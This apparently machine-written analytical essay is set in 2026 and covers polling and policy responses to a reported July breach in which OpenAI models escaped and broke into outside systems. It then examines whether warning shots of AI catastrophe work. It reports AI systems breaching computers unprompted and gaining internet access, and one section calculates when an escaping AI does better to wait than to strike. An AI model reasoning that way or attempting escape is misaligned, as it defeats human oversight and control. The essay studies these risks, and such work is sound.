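Two pollsters each asked a question before the breach and repeated it afterwards. About six weeks before the attack, YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and it asked again four days after OpenAI's admission (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and repeated the question in September.

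Other polls asked useful questions only once or measured something else. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. CBS News (2026) focused on jobs and government policy in May, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* focused on physical danger in September. Gallup (2026) measured trust in businesses. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine *The Argument*.

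| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Statement or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | – | AI is moving too fast | 71% |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | 2,064 adults, ±2.7 | Government policy will not ensure appropriate use of AI | two-thirds |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | – | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% |
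| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens, ±3.3 | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| CBS News | September | – | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | most |
| Quinnipiac University | September | 1,202 adults, about ±3.6 (estimated) | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% |
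| Quinnipiac University | September | the same poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Gallup | 2026 | – | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% |

Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample size for Quinnipiac's September poll. The estimated margin assumes that this poll had the same design as the March poll.

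YouGov's figure for "too quickly" fell by 2 points. If both polls had a margin of 3.3 points, the margin on the change is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so concern about the pace of AI may have risen slightly but is very unlikely to have surged. YouGov's early May figure of 71 per cent was 8 points higher than the July figure, but the question was worded slightly differently, so the gap does not show that the breach reduced concern.

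A real effect could also have been too small for these polls to detect. Suppose that a fifth of Americans had heard of the breach by late July. About 35 per cent of them would not already have thought that AI was moving too quickly. If the news had persuaded half of that group, the national figure would have risen by only:

0.20 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The invented figures describe a very persuasive event, yet its effect would still be smaller than the margin of error.

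Quinnipiac's two polls were much further apart, which gave the news more time to spread. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good fell from 55 to 53 per cent, again well within the margin of error. That share had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before anyone had heard of Mythos or the breach.

AP-NORC used different methods and answer options from YouGov, so its result of 64 per cent cannot extend YouGov's series or confirm that opinion stayed the same. Differences between pollsters can be large. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that another poll, earlier in September, found that only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Gallup's 2025 figure of 31 per cent for trust in businesses comes from a question about corporate behaviour in general. Verasight's April poll tested whether people knew who ran Anthropic, which has even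 less to do with the breach.

### Did fear of losing control increase?

People could have become more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their minds about its pace. Someone who already thought AI was moving too fast because of its effect on jobs might have started to worry about models escaping too, but would have given YouGov the same answer.

Differences in wording could explain why fear of AI appears to rise across three polls from before and after the breach. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 22 per cent of Americans agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. In mid-September, 63 per cent feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac reported that 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, including 35 per cent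 who were only "somewhat" concerned. The first poll used a statement that everyone will die, while Quinnipiac asked only about a potential threat, so many people could have given all three answers on the same day.

Coverage of the mid-September poll published by Politico also shows amplification. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, while Landymore's headline for the same poll was *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

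The best series on this subject comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov (2025) found concern rising again, to above its level in March of that year. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which YouGov published after the breach, reports that concern among liberals had grown from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

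The breach may have contributed to the increase among liberals, but part of that increase came before it. News of escaping models is also unlikely to have frightened only one side, so party politics is a likelier explanation for the gap. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46 per cent in August, almost unchanged since late 2024. Over that time, confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, changes that nearly cancelled out in the overall figure. Smaller changes may also have offset each other in YouGov's question about pace, where the share answering "too quickly" fell from 66 to 56 per cent among Republicans between June and July and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among independents.

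Even after the breach, 52 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves. There are no earlier results to compare these with, so the 33 per cent could be a big increase.

Two recent surveys may allow better tests if the organisations behind them repeat their questions. Fieldwork for Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) ended on 28 June, less than two weeks before the attack, and Pew has asked the survey's main question since 2021. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished surveying 1,320 adults two days before OpenAI's admission. New results from either organisation would be easier to interpret than any comparison above, although people will have heard plenty of other news about AI by then.

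The event may also have changed how much attention people paid to AI. Before it, *The Argument*'s poll found that 27 per cent of voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters held the first view without giving AI that priority, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. Belief in a catastrophe did not seem to make people care about it politically. Campaigners would learn more from a second poll on priorities than from another on fear.

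### What happened when people were told

Many Americans may not have known about the breach. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that an American research firm held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, using dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

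Most participants had reportedly not heard of the breach, although the first sessions took place only a week after OpenAI's admission. Learning about it reportedly made a future catastrophe seem plausible to them. Engagious recommends a three-stage story, which it says persuaded men and women of both ideologies to support safety rules. The story starts with problems people already recognise, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then presents the breach as a sign of what is emerging, and ends with catastrophic risks.

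That order makes sense because listeners who have never thought about an AI catastrophe have no example to help them imagine one. The breach is an example that has already happened, and it connects harm they can see with harm they would otherwise dismiss as science fiction.

This is still weak evidence about the public. The groups were small, and their members heard the story from a script written to persuade them. In ordinary life they might have seen it alongside a post calling it a publicity stunt. Engagious also made other changes to the script, so the breach may not fully explain people's reactions. A large survey could isolate the breach's effect by telling a random half of its sample about it and then asking everyone the same question about risk.

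The polls and focus groups suggest that the breach could persuade people who heard about it, but that too few heard about it, or remembered it for long enough, to change national opinion in July. By September it was more prominent. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes the breach and a resignation from Anthropic as capturing public attention together. Any change in opinion that autumn could therefore be due to either event, or to the warnings from AI executives that followed.

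### Political responses up to December 2026

On 11 July, while the attack was still going on but before they knew of it, demonstrators marched through San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. In the following months, politicians and companies did much more than they had after most earlier AI incidents, but almost none of it was legally binding.

The quickest response in Congress came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, when two members introduced a "kill switch" bill. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The breach very probably determined the timing, though the bill's sponsors may have had the idea already. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went further in explicit response to the breach, calling for compulsory independent testing, compulsory disclosure of security incidents and international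 cooperation.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The breach probably helped the letter attract signatures and attention, but the letter was mainly about AI that does AI research, a worry that predated July. The letter did not commit the government or the signatories' employers to anything.

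OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for achieving goals. This looks like a response to the breach, since it came four weeks after the admission. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Its immediate cause was a new incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

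These changes affected how OpenAI worked and slowed it down, but the company chose them and can reverse them. OpenAI had already promised in its safety framework to halt development if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability without adequate safeguards. When Platformer asked in July whether the models in the breach had reached that level, the company did not reply. The episode shows the weakness of a rule that the same company writes, interprets and enforces.

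In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The breach made such proposals easier to defend, but the executives were also reacting to the speed of progress in their own laboratories. None of them had to slow down as a result. President Trump opposed a slowdown because it might help China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules designed to benefit the companies they apply to.

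Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Casar's reaction in July suggests that the breach was one motive for the bill, which had not become law by December. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticises the bill's breadth. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. However, Quinnipiac found in September that only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Support was much broader, at 86 per cent, for making companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed them.

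The Trump administration took a smaller step. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a government group called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. The group commissioned a report on the risks, including loss of control, and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents. A reporting system would address one of the failures of July fairly directly, but companies would not have to use it unless the government required them to. These steps also do not establish that the breach was the reason for them.

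Hashim and Irwin also write that campaign money shifted before the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that supported safety rules had become a major force. This shift may affect future laws more than any single bill, although the breach was only one of many reasons for donors and voters to reconsider.

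International action was slower and weaker than after Chernobyl. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts fits the lesson of the July breach, when Hugging Face had to discover the attack by itself, but the connection is an inference. Unlike the Paris Call, the first Chernobyl treaty turned a similar lesson into a legal duty.

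China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Neither the announcement nor the essay was binding. The breach is an obvious example of what the essay describes, though Chinese officials had other reasons to regulate AI and had been doing so since 2023.

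The breach had little or no influence on the strongest new American AI law of that summer. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law in July, but the legislature had almost certainly passed it before the attack. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and under the state's constitution a bill passed after 31 May cannot normally take effect until the following June. News of the breach could at most have influenced the governor's decision to sign.

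## Whether AI could lack a warning that works

The breach of July 2026 was a warning shot, yet by December almost no binding rules had followed. Some people who doubt that a warning will prevent an AI catastrophe expect no clear warning before AI becomes too powerful to stop. Others expect warnings but think governments will fail to act on them in time.

### The smoke-filled room

The best-known argument that no clear warning will come is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Smoke entered a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire, either alone, in groups of three, or with two actors who noticed the smoke and kept writing. The researchers ended each session after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

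| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| Three students | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two calm actors | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in nearly every group:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98, or 98 per cent

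Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it removes that fear. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will be laughed at for leaving.

The experiment only partly supports this reading. Students who had stayed in their seats told the researchers they had decided there was no fire and that the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley thought each student had taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Kuran and Sunstein found the same two forces, embarrassment and mistaken inference, in the cascades they studied, and both would weaken if respected people looked worried. An alarm for AI might therefore be a public statement rather than an accident.

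Yudkowsky's essay is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. It argues that even the inventors of a technology often do not know that it is close, and that people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

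These are two famous failed forecasts, and the essay does not count the ones that came true. The nuclear case also includes a warning that worked. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The US government did act on the warning, but eventually by building the bomb.

The essay's more durable point is that every sign will be open to dispute. When a computer masters a difficult task, people learn that AI has improved, but they also learn that the task was easier than they had thought. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to conclude that chess did not need general intelligence. A sceptic can explain each later achievement the same way. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that no sign short of AGI itself would convince everyone that it was time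 to act.

### Would a dangerous system show itself early?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give a second argument for expecting no warning. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy first attempt that left people time to shut it down. If it was likely to lose, it would do better to behave well and wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in 2014. If they are right, good behaviour is poor evidence that an AI is safe, because an unsafe AI that was waiting would behave the same way.

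The usual reply is that weaker systems will fail first, and visibly. AI abilities are uneven, so a model might be good enough at hacking to attempt an escape but too poor a judge of its situation to see that the attempt will fail. Developers also replace and retrain their models often, which changes the value of waiting. Suppose that a system has a 5 per cent chance of escaping today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will still exist with the same goals by then. Waiting gives it a chance of:

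0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 per cent

The system does better to try today, even though it will fail 19 times in 20, and each failure could serve as a warning. If its chance of surviving unchanged were 50 per cent, waiting would give it a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, so it would have reason to wait. A system whose successors were likely to share its goals would also have reason to wait. The reply makes early warnings plausible but not certain.

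Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this, and answer the question in their title with "Maybe". They object that any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI than the one they fear, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the model had not been intelligent enough to detect the trick, and that a more intelligent model would solve the problem.

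That moves the dispute from whether warnings will come to whether anyone will respond well to them.

### Eight conditions for a warning that works

In 2026 a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions that a warning must meet to produce effective action. The table below applies them to two events that people often suggest as future warning shots.

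| Condition | What it requires | Pandemic made with AI help | Attack on infrastructure with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could realistically happen | Uncertain | Yes |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible afterwards | Uncertain | Probably |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Yes | Yes, if a vital service fails |
| Sudden | The effects arrive within a short time | Mostly | Yes, unless attacks worsen gradually |
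| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Doubtful | Likely in some cases |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | A credible policy with advocates is ready | For biosecurity more than for AI | For network security more than for AI |

A pandemic could easily do enough harm to frighten people, but they might not connect it with AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI help might carry no trace of that help. An AI company could search its records for the conversations involved, but it might have deleted them or might choose not to disclose them. The culprit might also have split the work among several accounts or used an open model on a private computer.

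A police investigation could establish the cause of an event where virology failed to. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and within a week police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Nobody seriously disputed this, but the disclosure had little effect on policy. The soldier was the only person who died, and the same information was available elsewhere.

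A severe pandemic could also come too late to be useful as a warning. Governments would have to deal with the sick and the dead, while AI companies would carry on, since their work depends more on computers than on shared offices. People would probably also want AI to help design the vaccine, which would make them less willing to restrict AI.

Attacks on infrastructure are easier to imagine because they have happened without AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. The American attack made a far greater impression on the public because drivers queued for petrol, although the attack on Ukraine was more technically impressive. AI agents have since carried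 out most of the work in some attacks on companies and governments. The speed of such an attack can show that AI was involved, and an AI company may recognise its own model's activity in its logs.

Within three weeks of the pipeline attack, the American federal agency responsible for transport security ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. The rule was binding, but it applied to the victims, not to the makers of hacking tools. A similar attack using AI would probably lead to demands for better defences, including AI defences. Anthropic has already argued that the abilities that help attackers also make its models vital for defenders. If the attacker was a hostile state, much of the public anger would be directed at that state rather than at AI.

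People can also get used to cyberattacks. If each one is slightly worse than the last, they may never feel that something has changed. Experts have predicted such attacks for years, so another would surprise few people.

The framework is useful for finding weak points but too strict as a list of requirements. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so firm attribution is not always necessary. The backlash condition reflects the researchers' goal of a halt. Plane crashes have led to many safety rules without turning the public against flying, and an AI accident could similarly lead to compulsory testing. Someone who thinks only a halt will prevent catastrophe would not count compulsory testing as success. Much of the disagreement about whether warnings "work" is about how much action would be enough.

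### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The US military had used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. The event was sudden and horrifying, and AI was plausibly involved, but nine months later the public still did not know how much AI had contributed.

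The first dispute was over who had fired the missile. On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence, according to ProPublica. The next day the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report of 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible.

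Meanwhile, many critics had blamed AI. On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The site had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings mentioned the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to miss all this. The Decoder describes a later report that an analyst had noticed the changes and written a note about them in 2019, but that nobody involved in the strike saw it because the military's systems were not connected.

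News coverage returned to AI in September. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed three causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Of these, the headline mentioned only the AI. The same month, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) covered a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believed that a person had made the final decision.

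These accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left an old naval building on the list, Maven could have recommended it from that list, and an officer could have approved it. Whether AI "caused" the deaths then depends on what would have happened without it, and the building might have been a target anyway. But AI also increased the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate gives some idea of the pressure on reviewers, though it doesn't measure the time spent on each target, since many people worked in parallel and had chosen some targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said the time available for review was "exceedingly small".

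Secrecy caused some of the uncertainty. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that after more than 120 days the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. The findings were still unpublished in late November. Accidents at companies can also be hard to investigate, but companies usually cannot classify the evidence.

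Firm proof that AI was at fault might not have changed much either. People could blame the Pentagon, Palantir or the decision to go to war, and not the companies that develop the most capable models. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary about the use of AI in the strikes, but also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. Human Rights Watch held the military responsible for failing to take precautions. That emphasis is legally correct, because a commander who uses unreliable software is still responsible for checking the target. It also gives the public less reason to see the deaths as a problem with AI.

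Attribution was much simpler in October 2023, when a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the accident. General Motors, which owned Cruise, later gave up its robotaxi business. Albergotti uses the case to argue that people judge deaths from automation differently from deaths that humans cause. The case also shows that one injury can bring quick, binding action when there is no driver to blame and a regulator already has the power to act. But the suspension applied only to Cruise, and its rival Waymo kept its cars on the road.

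### How likely is at least one success?

Even if each condition is likely to hold, all of them together may not be. Suppose that an alarming event has happened, so that seven of the eight conditions remain, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance that the event leads to effective action is:

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, or 21 per cent

There may be more than one event. With five independent events, the chance of at least one success is:

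1 − (1 − 0.21)⁵ ≈ 0.69, or 69 per cent

The same assumptions therefore support pessimism about any one warning and moderate optimism about a series of them. The result is also very sensitive to the starting guess:

| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that one event succeeds | Chance of at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 35% |
| 80% | 21% | 69% |
| 90% | 48% | 96% |

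The numbers help show how the independence assumptions affect the result. They are no use as a forecast, because nobody can estimate these chances to within 10 percentage points.

The seven conditions are unlikely to be independent. A sudden event is more likely to be visceral, and a visceral event gives advocates of a ready policy a larger audience. But some conditions conflict. A very early warning is likely to do less harm and so make less of an impression, and an event that experts foresaw well enough to have a policy ready will surprise them less. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is 21 per cent if they are independent, 80 per cent if they always hold or fail together, and possibly as low as zero if they conflict enough.

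Successive events are not independent either, because they face much the same politicians, companies and voters. Suppose there is an even chance that a country's politics are receptive, so that each event has a 40 per cent chance of success, or hostile, so that each has only a 2 per cent chance. The average is still 21 per cent. But the chance of at least one success in five is now:

½ × (1 − 0.60⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.51, or 51 per cent

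On these figures, a failed warning also lowers the estimated chance that the next one succeeds, from 21 to about 16 per cent after one failure and to 5 per cent after five. This is a mild version of the "law of continued failure" in Yudkowsky's essay. In the essay's example, a country so careless that it protects everyone's bank account with a nine-digit number will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

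Politics can change, though, and one event can affect the response to the next. A failed warning may still bring in campaigners, lead to a draft law or discredit a voluntary scheme, which would make the next warning more likely to work. But repeated incidents could also make people stop paying attention. Yudkowsky and Soares call one version of this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Somebody raises the alarm too early, others dismiss it, and they keep dismissing it as the evidence improves.

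### Preparing for the next warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to waiting for a warning shot. They think hoping for a disaster is callous, and also mistaken, because an unprepared public will not understand what has happened. They imagine an AI system that manages intensive care units and decides that some patients would be better off dead. The deaths would come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspected murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

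These campaigners conclude that most of the work has to be done before the event, so that people already know why a certain kind of failure would be alarming and what they could demand in response. The confusion over Minab gives this view some support. So does the reaction to ChatGPT, which immediately alarmed people who had thought for years about what a talking computer would imply, while others saw an amusing toy. But public education is slow, and nobody knows which failure to prepare people for. The campaigners' answer is to teach a general outlook instead of particular scenarios.

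Others would spend more of that effort on governments. They want draft laws, contacts with officials and agreed thresholds to be ready when an incident draws attention, as Kefauver's drug bill was. Governments find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger nobody has seen, but after a real failure, advocates can ask for a response to something that has happened. Committing publicly in advance to suspend a class of models if one escapes, for example, would also make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the incident did not count.

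Yudkowsky and Soares note that American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help them do it, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A small AI disaster might likewise give prepared politicians a way to ban superintelligence. But the example also shows that a plan prepared in advance can still be a poor response to the event. Campaigners who exaggerated a minor accident to justify a ban could lose the trust they would need later.

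A third group would rather rely on many small incidents, or doubts that a catastrophe is needed. They point out that concern about AI has grown without one, and that politicians have an unusually personal reason to act if they believe AI could kill them too. Engineers can also learn from small incidents. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded.

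Yudkowsky and Soares use the same story to argue that AI companies cannot learn in this way. NASA's engineers understood every part of their spacecraft, whereas AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a faulty component, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This objection is serious, but it applies more to the model than to the systems around it. OpenAI could not explain everything its models did in July, but it could find the flaw that had let them out and restrict their internet access. It is unclear whether such precautions would contain a far more capable system.

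Some people also worry that a warning could provoke an overreaction or push policy in the wrong direction. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Congress passed a large education bill within a year, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation was about three times its earlier level. Americans had seen a rival succeed, and they responded by racing to compete. A frightening demonstration of AI, especially Chinese or military AI, could easily have the same effect. Overreaction could also do harm. Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima probably caused deaths by prolonging the use of coal, and badly designed AI rules could block useful medicines or leave defenders without tools that attackers already have.

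Matthew Petti of the libertarian magazine Reason raised a related concern in September 2026, that people were worrying about AI acting by itself while governments were already using it to spy and kill. The deaths are real, and they are evidence that attention to one danger can crowd out another, but not that loss of control is unlikely. Closer checks on what AI systems do may help with both problems.

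### Predictions and the events of 2026

The prediction that no warning would come at all was wrong. Reason reported that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed during the summer that their software had broken into outside computers without being told to. Weaker systems did fail first, but not always visibly, since OpenAI took days to notice what its models had done. These incidents do not test the narrower claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence would give no warning, because none of the systems was close to being one.

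Yudkowsky's prediction that every sign would be open to dispute has held up well, as the argument over the July breach showed. But the fear of looking foolish, which was central to his 2017 essay, is now much weaker. Employees and heads of leading AI companies voiced their worries publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that computers could become "smart enough to kill us". By then, people disagreed more about what to do than about whether it was respectable to worry.

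Normalisation has so far been weaker than many expected. By mid-September, AI safety was "the talk of the town in Washington", in Reason's words, although a run of similar incidents in a few months could have made each one less newsworthy. It is too soon to know whether that attention will last.

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug", a description that no longer fits. They also wrote that the world had failed to use COVID-19 to ban the riskiest virus research. The American funding ban of July 2026 partly addresses that complaint, but it came more than six years after the outbreak began. If AI continues to advance at its present speed, even the right response could come far too late if it takes six years.

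The hardest prediction to dismiss is that governments will respond to warnings with measures that companies can ignore or reverse. The mostly voluntary response to the July breach fits this prediction well. The "kill switch" bill reached Congress within days, but by December it still lacked the votes and had not become law.
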